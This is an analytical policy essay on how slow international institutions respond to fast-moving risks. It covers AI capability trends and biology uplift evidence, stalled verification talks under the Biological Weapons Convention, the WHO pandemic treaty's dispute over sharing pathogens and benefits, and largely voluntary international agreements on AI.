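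A more fundamental objection to this calculation is that nobody knows whether the 10 per cent figure is correct. IRGC distinguishes risks with known probabilities from deeper uncertainty, where analysts can at best describe several plausible futures without saying how likely each one is. Even good probabilities can mislead over a long sequence of events. If the most likely outcome at each of five steps has an 80 per cent chance, the chance that all five occur is only 33 per cent (0.8⁵). IRGC's guidelines therefore recommend working with scenarios, so that decision-makers can look for measures that would do reasonably well in most of them.

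This is good advice, but governments still have to decide whether to regulate now or wait for proof. A government that waits is acting as though the danger were small or proof were likely to come in time, even if it has estimated neither. Two governments that disagree can at least use the arithmetic to find out which assumption they disagree on.

Governments have acted together before they had full proof of a risk. IRGC describes the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, as the first international environmental agreement to require immediate action before scientists understood all the consequences. But scientists had identified the threat in 1974 and found the hole over Antarctica in 1985, so negotiators had thirteen years of research. Industry then developed a substitute within three years, which suggests that governments can overestimate the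 cost of acting early when the rule gives companies a reason to innovate. It is less clear that companies could find a substitute for a general-purpose technology like AI.

### How AI and biotechnology widen the gap

One way to measure how fast AI is advancing is the task horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR, an American organisation that tests AI systems, estimated in *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) that OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a task horizon of 3.5 minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) gives at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, evaluated in March 2026. The horizon grew at least 270-fold in three years. A treaty reviewed every five years could have gone without a review in that time.

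The two figures are not strictly comparable. One is dated by release and the other by evaluation, and METR corrected its method in March 2026, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent. METR also considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with its present set of tasks. The broad trend still holds, because a 20 per cent error is small beside a 270-fold increase. Its meaning for regulators is less clear, because systems still fail half the time on tasks of the measured length, and a longer task horizon does not by itself show that a system can help anyone cause an epidemic.

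Evidence on biology is more direct but harder to interpret. In September 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported that they had used AI to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and that some of the designs worked in the laboratory. Such viruses do not infect people and may help doctors treat antibiotic-resistant infections. The developers had kept viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of the AI's training data. The result still matters for regulation because safety rules based on lists of known pathogens are harder to apply to a virus with no exact natural counterpart.

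These were expert scientists in well-equipped laboratories. Governments also want to know whether AI would help people without training. Hong and colleagues (February 2026) tested this in a randomized trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They assigned 153 novices to work on laboratory tasks with either the internet alone or the internet and AI models available in mid-2025, and found no significant difference in how many completed the core tasks. About 5 per cent of the group with AI completed them, compared with nearly 7 per cent of those without it.

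Those percentages amount to four or five people in each group, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. When Hong and colleagues pooled results across the individual tasks, their best estimate was that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from about a quarter less likely to more than two and a half times as likely. A government that opposes regulation can fairly say that the best available experiment found no significant help, while one that favours it can fairly reply that the experiment did not rule out substantial help. Their disagreement involves what Renn calls ambiguity as well as uncertainty, because a larger trial would narrow the range but would not settle how much added risk to tolerate.

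The trial's results were also out of date by the time they appeared in February 2026, because the trial took place in the summer of 2025 and developers had since released newer models. Nobody appears to have published a comparable trial of 2026 models. A regulator who insists on experimental proof about the systems people are using now may never get it, because developers release new models before each trial is finished.

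Some evidence about AI does arrive quickly. Evaluators can test a model within weeks, whereas asbestos took decades to cause cancer. In the worked example, quicker testing raises the chance of timely proof and strengthens the case for waiting. But the quick tests measure a model's performance on set tasks, while governments most need to know what people can do with its help, which requires trials with human participants. Governments could shorten the delay by funding such trials continuously, so that the laboratory, volunteers and method are ready before each new model is released.

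## Why does the Biological Weapons Convention still lack verification?

The drafters of the Biological Weapons Convention avoided one part of the pacing problem by banning purposes instead of listing microbes, so the treaty already covers viruses that nobody has designed yet. Analysts call this rule the general purpose criterion. Richard Guthrie notes in CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025) that many credit its wording for the treaty's wide reach after fifty years.

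But the same rule makes a breach hard to prove. An inspector who finds a tank of anthrax bacteria has to work out what it is for, which would not be necessary with an undeclared nuclear warhead.

The treaty also requires its parties to destroy any stocks or convert them to peaceful use, not to help anyone else acquire biological weapons, and to enforce the ban at home. It provides no inspectors to check that they comply. A party that suspects another can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation. When Russia complained in 2022 about American-supported laboratories in Ukraine, only China joined it in voting for an investigation.

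The nearest thing to monitoring is an information exchange that the parties agreed to in 1986. By 9 December 2025, 117 of the 189 parties had submitted that year's report, a record for the sixth year in a row, but governments broadly agree that the reports are not detailed enough to show whether a state is complying. Bhutan's delegation said that small states fail to report mainly because they lack staff and money, so a missing report is weak evidence that a state is hiding something.

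### Why inspections are hard

Nuclear and chemical inspectors can compare how much material enters a plant with how much leaves, and ask about any that is missing. This method works poorly in biology because living organisms reproduce and die. A laboratory could grow a large culture from a small sample, then destroy the culture before an inspection, and its records of the original sample would still be correct.

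Inspectors would also find the same equipment in a vaccine factory as in a weapons programme. Suppose they visit 1,000 laboratories, one of which hides weapons work. They have an 80 per cent chance of flagging that laboratory as suspicious, but they also flag 5 per cent of the legitimate ones. They would then flag about fifty legitimate laboratories, and the chance that any given flagged laboratory was the one hiding weapons work would be less than 2 per cent. A government with a weapons programme could therefore plausibly claim that its flagged laboratory was legitimate.

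Supporters of verification can reply that inspections do not have to be conclusive to deter cheating. If each yearly visit had an independent 20 per cent chance of exposing a hidden programme, five visits would have a 67 per cent chance of exposing it. The real figure would probably be lower, since a state that can hide its work from one visit can use the same methods at the next. Still, a modest risk of exposure could deter a government with only a weak reason to cheat. Routine visits would also give honest governments a reason to keep their records accurate.

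The parties therefore have to decide how much verification is enough, and they cannot settle that with science alone. Doubling the budget for training laboratory staff might train twice as many people, but as Guthrie points out, doubling the verification budget does not double anyone's confidence that other states are complying.

### The protocol that failed in 2001

Governments have studied the technical side of verification in detail only once. Their expert group, VEREX, identified 21 possible on-site and off-site measures and reported in September 1993 that some would strengthen the Convention. In 1994 a special conference created the Ad Hoc Group to negotiate a legally binding protocol.

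The talks collapsed in July 2001, when the American ambassador, Donald Mahley, said the United States could not support the draft protocol, even with amendments. He argued that its inspections would not catch or deter a determined cheat, and would endanger American biodefence work and companies' trade secrets. The US government also worried that the protocol would weaken export controls.

Inspectors who can look anywhere and take any sample are more likely to find a weapons programme, but also more likely to learn how a country defends itself against disease or how a company makes a drug. Restricting their access to protect those secrets would have made the inspections easier to evade. The United States had a large biodefence programme and biotechnology industry, so it had more to lose from intrusive inspections than most countries.

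The American objection was decisive because the Ad Hoc Group worked by consensus. Several delegations wanted to carry on without the United States, but the rule did not allow it. They might not have succeeded anyway. Ambassador Meyer, who now chairs the working group and attended the last stages of the talks as a Brazilian diplomat, recalls that states still disagreed widely on many fundamental issues. A protocol without the United States would also have left many of the world's most advanced laboratories uninspected.

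No group of governments has thoroughly re-examined the science of verification since 1993, although biology has changed greatly. The parties never formally ended the Ad Hoc Group's mandate, so a few delegations still suggest starting from its draft. Others would rather start afresh and draw only lessons from the old talks.

### The second attempt

The parties did not put verification back on their agenda until December 2022, when their review conference created a working group. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) lists the group's seven topics: assistance for peaceful biology, new science, transparency, compliance and verification, national laws, help for victims of an attack, and the Convention's own organisation and money. The conference told the group to work by consensus and to finish before the end of 2025 if it could.

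In a statement republished by EIN Presswire as *The Ninth Biological Weapons Convention Review Conference*, the United States called the outcome a step forward, though it had wanted more. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the conference, later said it had broken "a 21-year-old deadlock".

The group missed its 2025 target but then moved faster. Delegates had agreed on roughly 60 per cent of the draft text at the start of the February 2026 session, 75 per cent by its end, and 93.5 per cent after the August session, counting both formal and informal agreement. All of this agreement is provisional. On the first morning of the August session, some delegations refused to confirm in public what they had accepted in informal talks, and Meyer asked them why they had sent anyone.

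The percentage also measures the amount of text without accounting for its difficulty. Meyer warned in February that the remaining passages might be the hardest, because they involved political choices that better drafting could not settle. The group's last session is scheduled for 7–11 December 2026.

Even if delegates agree on every word of the draft, the Convention will not have verification, because the draft would only create another working group to discuss it. The group would meet for a proposed twenty days a year and would also decide by consensus. It would study compulsory declarations, laboratory visits, investigations of alleged breaches and the possibility of a permanent organisation. It would also have to protect national security and intellectual property, which were among the American concerns in 2001.

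### Should verification be legally binding?

The proposed group's mandate would include "possible legally-binding measures", the compromise wording from 2022. In February 2026, some delegations again objected to the word "possible", arguing that no effective verification system has ever been voluntary. Others thought a legally binding core could work alongside political commitments, according to CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). Delegates proposed several amendments but did not settle the matter. A Dutch diplomat then consulted the room and concluded that the original sentence was still the best available.

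In a November 2025 policy paper, China called for the parties to negotiate a binding protocol with "an effective verification mechanism". Russia and Iran have called for a binding protocol for years. In August 2026, the United States raised questions about the words "legally-binding". India asked that any arrangement apply equally to all parties.

The states that want legally binding verification have a good argument, because a government with something to hide can decline a voluntary visit. But voluntary measures could begin sooner and would let states try out methods before committing to them. Some states fear that such trials would become a substitute for binding verification. Since nobody has tested a modern inspection system for biology on a large scale, trial visits seem worthwhile whether or not verification should be legally binding.

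States have also disagreed about which duties to verify. The United States proposed covering only Articles I and II, which ban the weapons and require their destruction. Many other states objected. Some wanted to add the ban on helping others acquire the weapons, and some wanted to add Article X, which would mean also checking whether rich countries were sharing technology. On the last day in August, delegates provisionally accepted almost all of a compromise on scope that used language from Article I. CBW Events reports no similar agreement on legal force.

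The American position also changed in September 2025, when President Trump told the General Assembly that his government would pioneer an AI system to verify the ban, one "that everyone can trust". Guthrie doubts that governments would trust a system that cannot show how it reached its conclusions, and warns that it might leak any secret data used to train it. UNODA lists an August 2026 event in Geneva, held by the United States and Germany, on more modest uses of AI in carrying out the treaty. Such tools might help officials compare declarations with trade records or scientific papers, but they would not give anyone the right to enter a laboratory.

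### Sanctions and denied exports

Meyer set aside what diplomats call "unilateral coercive measures", mainly economic and trade sanctions, early in the August session because the issue was so divisive. It is part of a long-running dispute over whether importing countries may challenge a refused export licence.

Both sides of the dispute over export controls can quote earlier review conferences. Six said states should not use the ban on helping weapons programmes as a reason to restrict peaceful trade, and three called for effective national export controls. These statements are compatible in principle, but the exporter has to guess what the buyer will do with a fermenter, and a buyer who is wrongly refused may lose years of medical research.

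The chair asked Australia and the Netherlands, which both have export controls, to look for new wording with Cuba, which is under American sanctions. India and Norway led a separate group on sanctions. By the end of the week, delegates had agreed on a paragraph about restrictions on transfers by rewriting it to recall what earlier conferences had said, though they left part of it unresolved. Restating earlier positions produces agreement because it leaves the rules unchanged, so importers still cannot challenge a refusal.

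Verification could ease the dispute over export controls, since an exporter that could check how a buyer used its equipment would have less reason to refuse the sale. But importing states want better access to equipment before they accept new inspections, while exporting states do not want to relax their controls without better assurances.

### Who pays for assistance?

Sweden and Canada have instructions to accept only voluntary funding for the planned assistance fund. South Africa would find a compulsory share easier to pay because its financial rules make voluntary payments difficult. Compulsory shares would make the fund's income predictable, but poorer countries would be paying towards their own assistance. All the parties would also have to agree on the budget, and delegates would probably settle on a small sum to get that agreement.

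The draft now relies on voluntary contributions, so delegates are arguing over who may contribute. In August the United States opposed accepting money from outside the treaty's membership, a restriction that would exclude the European Union. Every other delegation that spoke wanted a wider pool of donors. Guthrie writes that the Americans did not make their concerns clear and appeared to have changed their policy. Russia objects to letting observers speak at the Convention's meetings, and large donors would take part in the fund's steering group as observers.

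Neither dispute is about whether a laboratory in a poor country should be able to detect an outbreak. Guthrie would judge the fund by whether it attracts money that donors would not otherwise have given. He was struck by how seldom delegates asked how to design it to do that.

### Consensus inside the new bodies

Delegates also disagree about whether the bodies they are creating should need consensus for every decision. Guthrie observes that the few strongest supporters of this requirement include states that have recently blocked consensus, and he names two recent blockers, Iran and Russia. Requiring consensus would prevent rivals from outvoting a state, which matters a great deal when the decision is whether that state has broken the treaty. Other delegations fear that it would give each state a veto over routine work.

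A related dispute is whether the annual meeting of the parties should be able to take decisions, or only the review conference every five years. If only the review conference could appoint a committee's members and it failed to agree on them, the committee might stay empty for five years. The parties avoided a similar delay when the 2016 review conference, unable to agree on a work programme, passed the task to the next annual meeting, which adopted one.

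This solution depends on a working annual meeting, and the parties have not had one since 2022. In 2023, 2024 and 2025, Russia objected to the rules on observers, which limited each meeting to procedural matters. The 2025 meeting opened and closed on the same day.

Meyer limited vetoes during the drafting by refusing, at Canada's suggestion, any amendment that only one delegation supported. He told the room that "consensus here is not a veto". This saved time, but a delegation whose amendment is refused can still reject the whole report at the end.

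### Why science advice has to wait for assistance

The proposed science advisory mechanism would have two main parts. A Review Group, open to all parties, would report to them every year and compile its findings for each review conference. A smaller Reporting Committee of up to 25 experts would do much of the detailed work. Its members would act as individuals, not as government representatives, and the parties would fund them through compulsory contributions so that they did not depend on a sponsor.

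Temporary groups could examine particular subjects, normally after sixty days' notice, or sooner if their members agreed. That would help with subjects that can change a great deal between review conferences, such as AI-designed viruses. The chair took some of the design from the chemical weapons treaty's science board.

Delegates have not settled how to choose the experts. Most want fair representation by region and gender, but the United States wants to remove any mention of either. Delegates have also argued over whether the experts must agree on their conclusions. Many would accept a report that sets out differing views, which is sensible, because experts forced to agree might leave out the uncertain dangers that governments most need to hear about.

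No technical reason prevents the parties from creating the scientific review mechanism on its own. Diplomats tied it to the assistance mechanism because governments want different things from the treaty. Those most concerned with security want early warning of new threats, while many developing countries want the help with peaceful biology that Article X promises them. In 2022 the parties could not have reached consensus without the promise of an assistance mechanism. Neither side now expects to get its mechanism without accepting the other's, and delegates have reordered paragraphs so that the two texts match.

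Linking the two mechanisms gives both sides a reason to compromise, but it also means that a dispute over donors' rights can delay advice on viruses. In 2024 many states tried to separate both mechanisms from the wider talks by calling a special conference in 2025 to adopt them. Russia blocked the plan near the end of the working group's session that December, based on a reading of the group's mandate that the plan's supporters did not share.

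### Why failure could mean 2032

The working group can only make recommendations, and its mandate ends with the December session. The table shows what would probably follow.

| | If delegates agree in December 2026 | If they do not |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 review conference | Could create both mechanisms and the verification group | Has no agreed report to adopt, and may have to start new talks |
| 2028–2031 | The mechanisms operate, and the verification group meets for up to 80 days | At best, states negotiate the mechanisms again |
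| 2032 review conference | Receives the verification report and could open negotiations | Could adopt the results of the new talks |

The 2027 conference could still rescue the package itself, or states could call a special conference before 2032, but by past practice either would need consensus. Guthrie thinks many states would refuse to pay for another four years of talks that might also fail. Some individual delegates have begun to wonder whether to work instead through the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons. The Protocol has no equivalent of the Convention's Article X, so they would not have to balance science advice against assistance, but they would probably lose the support of the states that care most about assistance.

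On his last working day in Geneva, Bencini warned the August session that the process "risks imploding". If it did, he said, the parties would return to where they stood in 2021, because they would not repeat what they had done in 2022.

Even in the favourable case, negotiations on binding verification would begin only around 2032. States would then have to agree on a text, ratify it and hire inspectors. At the December 2025 session, some delegates noted that even if legal negotiations started immediately, a new organisation would need a decade or more to start operating.

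### Short horizons or old conflicts?

The Convention's secretariat has three permanent posts and a fourth that expires in 2027. The draft would make the fourth permanent and add three more. UN staff estimate that the verification group would cost about $600,000 a year, roughly 30 per cent of the Convention's current annual budget, which implies a budget of about $2 million. Guthrie puts the cost of the whole first phase at two to three times the current budget, or about $4 million to $6 million. Even the higher figure is less than a tenth of what the chemical weapons organisation spends each year.

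Short-termism seems a more likely explanation for the convention's lack of funding than for its other problems. Governments describe biological threats as urgent, yet many hold their contributions to international bodies to zero growth, and diplomats have struggled to get even small increases approved. Bencini complained of a "complete imbalance" between the risk and the resources. These blanket limits are not based on any judgement about biological weapons, though a government could reasonably doubt that three more officials would make it safer.

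Changes of government and staff also cause delay. In 2022 the United States argued for endorsing the Tianjin guidelines, a Chinese-backed set of guidelines for scientists, but in 2025 it refused to endorse them unless other guidelines were mentioned too. Other delegations cannot easily make concessions in return for an American promise that the next administration may drop. Diplomats also change posts often, which adds to the delay.

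The disputes over exports and inspections are much older than any of the governments now arguing about them. An American president planning twenty years ahead would still want to protect biodefence secrets, and an equally patient Iranian government would still want sanctions lifted. Planning that far ahead could even make them more stubborn, as in Fearon's account of bargaining. Russia is harder to classify because it has relied on procedural objections, and Guthrie, who has watched these meetings for twenty years, cannot tell whether its many amendments are meant to improve the text or to use up time.

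A larger budget and longer postings would therefore give the Convention a better secretariat and perhaps earlier science advice. But verification depends on concessions such as the United States opening its laboratories or exporting countries giving up control of their licences, and these changes alone would not bring them about.

The treaty's defenders can still point out that biological weapons did not become widespread. The Convention made them illegitimate, so a government that wanted them had to work in secret and could not openly train an army to use them.

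However, the ban did not stop the Soviet Union, which ratified the treaty and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992. Other states may have held back partly because biological weapons are difficult to make and can infect the attacker's own population. If new tools make these weapons easier to produce or control, the restraint of the past fifty years will be a less reliable guide to what governments will do.

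## Why was the covid-19 pandemic not enough to finish a pandemic treaty?

Unlike diplomats working on biological weapons, those negotiating a pandemic treaty had a recent catastrophe to spur them on. Covid-19 killed up to twenty million people, according to estimates cited in allAfrica's *Open Letter to Leaders of G7, G20, Brics and All Nations* (2026). The WHO issued the letter in June to remind leaders that people, in their grief, had promised themselves never to be so unprepared again. Several of the policy workers whom Nathan and Hyams interviewed thought that governments act only after a disaster, but covid-19 suggests that a disaster alone is not enough.

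In December 2021, the pandemic led the WHO's members to create a body to negotiate a treaty, and on 20 May 2025 they adopted the Pandemic Agreement. KBIA's *There's a global pandemic treaty that's signed -- and in 'limbo.'* (2026) explains that they managed this only by putting off the most contentious part, the annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS). The annex will govern how countries share dangerous pathogens and their genetic data, and how they share the resulting vaccines, tests and drugs.

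When members adopted the treaty, they told a new working group to finish the annex in time for the May 2026 assembly (WHO, 2025). The group missed that deadline, and members gave it another year. They also allowed for a special session in 2026 if it finished early, but *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) reported that people close to the talks thought this unlikely. The ninth round ended on 13 November 2026 with a renewed commitment to finish by May 2027, according to WHO. Negotiators will meet again in January, February and March 2027 (Boursorama, *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies*, 2026).

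### Why nobody can sign yet

Under Article 31 of the agreement, states can sign only after the assembly adopts the annex ("The World and Japan" Database, 2025). The treaty then enters into force thirty days after the sixtieth state ratifies it. Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand who co-chairs an independent panel on pandemics, estimated in May 2026 that entry into force could be two to three years away (The Straits Times, *WHO states strike deal to extend talks on pandemic treaty*, 2026). On that estimate, the treaty would take effect eight or nine years after the WHO declared covid-19 a pandemic.

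The rule on signature protects the countries that most want the annex. If the annex had been proposed after the treaty came into force, it would have been treated as an amendment, which binds only the parties that accept it. A country with a large drug industry could then have joined the treaty without the annex. Under the rule, any country that ratifies the treaty also accepts the annex.

The drawback is that the rest of the treaty has to wait too, including duties to plan disease surveillance, train health workers and try to publish the terms of vaccine purchases. The harm from this delay is hard to estimate. States accepted many of these duties only "subject to the availability of resources", so ratification might not change much in countries that are short of money. In their 2025 resolution, members also urged each other to follow the agreement voluntarily if a pandemic comes before it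 takes effect.

### What the two sides want

Under Article 12, each participating manufacturer would sign a binding contract with the WHO. In a pandemic emergency, the company would aim to give the WHO access to 20 per cent of its vaccines, drugs and tests as it produced them. It would donate at least 10 per cent of its production and reserve the rest of the 20 per cent for the WHO at affordable prices. The WHO's share would go where the risk and need were greatest. The annex still has to define a "participating manufacturer".

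*Pandemic treaty negotiations are at an impasse* (Lambert, 2026) reports that about 80 per cent of the covid-19 vaccine doses given in the first seven months went to high-income countries and 1 per cent went to low-income countries. Low-income countries have roughly a tenth of the world's people, so half of the WHO's planned one-fifth share of doses would have roughly matched their share of the population.

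Lower-income countries say that rich countries received the genetic data almost at once during covid-19 and then bought up the vaccines, so companies should have to accept binding terms before they get such data. Algeria, speaking for the Africa Group, warned in November that "access by design and benefit by convenience" would not earn the trust of countries that supply pathogens (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*). Indonesia said no country wanted its response to depend on charity. More than eighty states had submitted draft standard contracts by December 2025, and nearly every regional bloc that spoke at the start of the September round wanted contracts (Cullinan, 2026, *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma*).

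The European Union and other industrialised countries accept some sharing of products but don't want to make it a condition of seeing the data. They object to a contract that would bind every user in full from the earliest stage of research, even if no product resulted. They think this could slow research, burden small companies and tempt scientists to bypass the system. The drug industry's best example is from early January 2020, when Chinese scientists uploaded the new coronavirus's genome to a public database. David Reddy, who heads the industry's international federation, says this early access helped scientists develop a vaccine so quickly and "worked incredibly well".

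It did work well for developing vaccines. But lower-income countries are complaining about who received them, and open data did nothing about that.

In July 2026 the two sides each put forward a model.

| | Africa Group's Federated Model | European Union's Hybrid Model |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds pathogens and data | The countries or regions that supply them | Existing laboratories and databases, under common rules |
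| How users get access | By accepting a data agreement and signing a benefit-sharing contract with the WHO | By several routes, with different conditions |
| What opponents fear | Slower research and fewer participating companies | Companies that take the data and give nothing back |

Both models include a network of laboratories coordinated by the WHO, legally binding contracts of some kind, and a permanent identifier that links each sample to any genetic sequence scientists derive from it. They differ mainly in when a user becomes bound to share benefits.

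Eleven lawyers signed a brief against the European model, according to *Legal Experts Warn Proposed Pandemic Deal Undermines Equity*, a statement by the AIDS Healthcare Foundation, which was one of the organisations that submitted the brief. They object to a "green" route with no benefit-sharing conditions and an "orange" route on which users only promise to sign a contract later. They argue that neither route gives the legal certainty that Article 12 requires, and that nobody can enforce duties against anonymous users or check whether they are dangerous.

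The second argument is stronger, especially for people worried about engineered pathogens. But Article 12 calls for both "traceability measures and open access to data", so each side can find support in it. States agreed on that wording in 2025 without agreeing on how to combine traceability with open access.

Each side also blames the other for the delay. The European Union's negotiator, Americo Zampetti, warned of "ideological polarisation" (Cullinan, 2026, *As Pandemic Talks Resume, EU Diplomat Sharply Criticises 'Ideological Polarisation'*). Guilherme Faviero of the AIDS Healthcare Foundation's public health institute says key developed countries have repeatedly held up progress (Hindustan Times, *WHO's pandemic pact paralysed over pathogen sharing*).

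The WHO's constitution lets its assembly adopt a treaty by a two-thirds vote, so a single state cannot veto the pandemic treaty as it could a protocol on biological weapons. Developing countries might have enough votes to adopt it. But if they outvoted the countries where most large drug companies are based, those countries could decline to ratify, and the WHO would have few manufacturers to sign contracts with.

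### Sharing a virus as a computer file

Cheap genetic sequencing has weakened the bargaining position of countries where new pathogens emerge. When vaccine makers needed a physical sample, the country that had it could refuse to send it. Scientists can now sequence a virus locally and share its genome as a file, which a company can use to begin designing a vaccine without a sample. Once the file is public, anyone can copy it, so the country has much less to withhold.

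A company may also be able to get the sequence elsewhere, perhaps from a traveller who falls ill in Paris. Suppose it expects to make 100 million doses, which cost $5 each to produce and sell for $15. If it sold them all, it would make a profit of $1 billion. If it instead donated 10 million doses and sold another 10 million to the WHO at cost, its profit would fall to $750 million. It would therefore sign the contract only if access through the WHO were worth at least $250 million more than access by another route. Getting the data a month earlier might be worth that much, but getting it two days earlier probably would not.

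Developing countries conclude from this arithmetic that the other routes need to be closed by registering users and tracking data, while industrialised countries conclude that the terms need to be lighter, or companies will use those routes.

Pakistan, speaking for the Eastern Mediterranean region, replied in November that a sequence being available somewhere is not the same as countries having timely, lawful and traceable access to it. It added that countries would share faster if they could see what they got in return. This argument is reasonable, because researchers still need physical samples for some of their work and companies prefer not to build a product on data they may have no right to use. It becomes less convincing if many countries stay outside the system and share their data freely.

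Countries also disagree about how soon to report a new pathogen. Ramakrishnan (2026) reports in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, published by Third World Network, which advises developing countries, that developed countries want governments to notify the WHO within 24 hours of identifying a pathogen with pandemic potential. Other countries want to assess the risk first, because scientists may find such a virus in a remote area where it threatens nobody yet. One developing-country delegate said that they could not accept a duty to share while developed countries refused contracts and benefits early in an outbreak.

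That delegate has a point, because some developed countries wanted access to pathogens that might cause smaller emergencies but would not promise products during those emergencies. An outbreak that never becomes a pandemic can still kill many people in the country that reports it.

### The American withdrawal

The United States announced in January 2025 that it would leave the WHO. It says its withdrawal took effect on 22 January 2026, according to *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal* (2026) from Rebel News, an outlet hostile to the treaty. American diplomats have taken no part in the negotiations on the annex. The United States has instead been making deals with individual countries, many of which agree to send it pathogen data directly in return for health aid.

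Lambert reports that these deals could be undermining the talks, and the worked example suggests how. A company that can get data through an American deal gains less by signing with the WHO. A poor country may also prefer aid this year to a share of vaccines in a pandemic that might not come for decades, particularly if its leaders do not expect to be in office by then. If American drug companies decline to sign, the treaty does not oblige their government to press them.

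Still, the American withdrawal cannot be the main reason for the deadlock. The other members adopted the main agreement four months after the United States announced it was leaving, and they are now divided over contracts. If the United States had stayed, it might well have sided with the other countries that have large drug industries, and compulsory terms would have been no easier to agree on.

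### Panic and neglect

Public health experts often blame poor preparation on a cycle of "panic and neglect", in which governments spend heavily during an outbreak and lose interest once it fades. Voters in New Orleans behaved similarly after Hurricane Katrina.

The WHO's finances partly fit this pattern. In 2022, with the pandemic fresh in mind, members agreed to raise their dues, and in 2024 they strengthened the international rules on reporting outbreaks. By May 2026, when the WHO was responding to a new Ebola outbreak, it had cut its budget, and its fund for the first days of an outbreak was far below target.

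The WHO's budget cut followed the American withdrawal, which was one government's decision about one organisation, so it does not prove that governments in general have lost interest. Most of the money for laboratories, hospitals and vaccine stockpiles is in national budgets, and the WHO's accounts therefore cannot show whether the world spends more on preparedness than in 2019.

At the World Health Summit in October 2026, health officials and drug company executives urged governments to break the cycle by treating preparedness as "biodefence", a part of national security rather than an optional health expense (Sassmannshausen, 2026, *Treat Pandemic Preparedness As Strategic 'Biodefence', Industry And Health Leaders Urge*). Defence budgets may be easier to protect between emergencies, though the executives would benefit from steady government orders. The idea could also make the annex harder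 to finish, because a government that regards vaccines as a security asset may be less willing to let a fifth of them go abroad.

### Lost interest or hard bargaining?

Governments probably have not lost interest in pandemics, since they keep attending the negotiations and rejecting weak compromises. They have sent delegates to nine formal rounds since July 2025, two of which lasted about a fortnight each. South Africa's representative told the 2026 assembly that "a hollow annex is worse than no annex". In September, some delegations told Third World Network that negotiators saw no reason to rush, given the stakes.

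The two sides are arguing about who will get vaccines in a pandemic that may be many years away, which they would hardly do if they cared only about the next election. Fearon's account of bargaining fits better, since a lasting deal gives each side a reason to hold out for better terms. Most of the delay since May 2025 therefore seems to come from a dispute over distribution, while neglect better explains the state of the WHO's emergency fund.

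Covid-19 gave governments a reason to want a treaty, but it also worsened the dispute over distribution and left them with opposing views of what the treaty should contain. Suerie Moon, of the Geneva Graduate Institute, says that countries in the global south have "very bitter memories" of the pandemic and want ironclad guarantees. Drug companies, meanwhile, learned from the pandemic that open data lets them work at record speed.

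Short-term incentives may have played a larger part in the decision to postpone the annex. *The Pandemic Agreement Is Adopted* (Greenup and Morich, 2025) describes an "arduous" three-year negotiation with tense trade-offs at the end. Postponing the annex let ministers announce a treaty in May 2025 without settling its most expensive promise. It may also have saved the rest of the agreement, which could have collapsed if they had insisted on finishing everything at once. The postponement has added at least two years to the process.

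Tedros, the WHO's Director-General, told negotiators in November 2026 that they did not need to "design a perfect system for all time" and could strengthen it with experience. This is sensible advice for an untried system, but developing countries have reason to be wary of it, because once states can sign the treaty, they can no longer hold it back to get better terms, and a manufacturing country could refuse any later amendment.

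## What have states agreed on AI, and why does so little of it bind them?

Governments have adopted a pandemic treaty, though it is not yet open for signature. They have not begun to negotiate a worldwide treaty on AI, and most of their AI agreements are voluntary. The table sorts the main arrangements by what they require.

| Arrangement | What it obliges participants to do | Cost of ignoring it |
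|---|---|---|
| Summit declarations, from 2023 | Nothing in law | Criticism |
| Company commitments, 2024 | Nothing in law; companies promised to set and respect their own risk limits | Criticism |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue, 2025 | The panel must report every year; states need do nothing | None |
| US–China dialogue, 2026 | Talk to each other | Loss of the other side's cooperation |
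| White House accord, 2026 | Nothing in law; companies promised internal controls and outside auditors | Criticism |
| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | States that ratify must protect human rights and democracy when public bodies use AI | Questions from other parties |
| European Union's AI Act, 2024 | Companies selling AI in the EU must meet its rules | Fines |

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

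Britain held the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They promised to study the risks together, but accepted no limits on what they or their companies could build.

At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised more than governments had. Each said it would publish the level of risk it considered intolerable, and would not develop or release a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. A company can later raise its limit, however, and the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) reports that developers still define these limits themselves, without standard tests or outside checks.

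About sixty countries signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, but the United States and Britain refused. India held the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. The word "safety" had disappeared from the summits' titles, partly because more developing countries were taking part and wanted to discuss jobs and access as well as catastrophes. Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva in 2027, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

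### A treaty with wide exemptions

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states separate from the European Union, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The treaty's parties must ensure that public authorities' use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must also assess AI's risks to these values and give people a way to challenge harmful decisions.

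The treaty's exemptions cover much of what worries people about advanced AI. Article 3 excludes national defence, and parties need not apply the treaty to activities that protect their national security. Each party may either apply the treaty's duties to private companies or deal with the risks from them by "other appropriate measures". The treaty also excludes research and development on unreleased systems, the stage at which developers do their riskiest experiments, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

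The convention needs only five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three by Council of Europe members, while the Pandemic Agreement needs sixty. A low threshold lets willing states start early, but the convention binds only the states that ratify it. The United States signed the convention in September 2024, under President Biden, but signing alone does not bind it.

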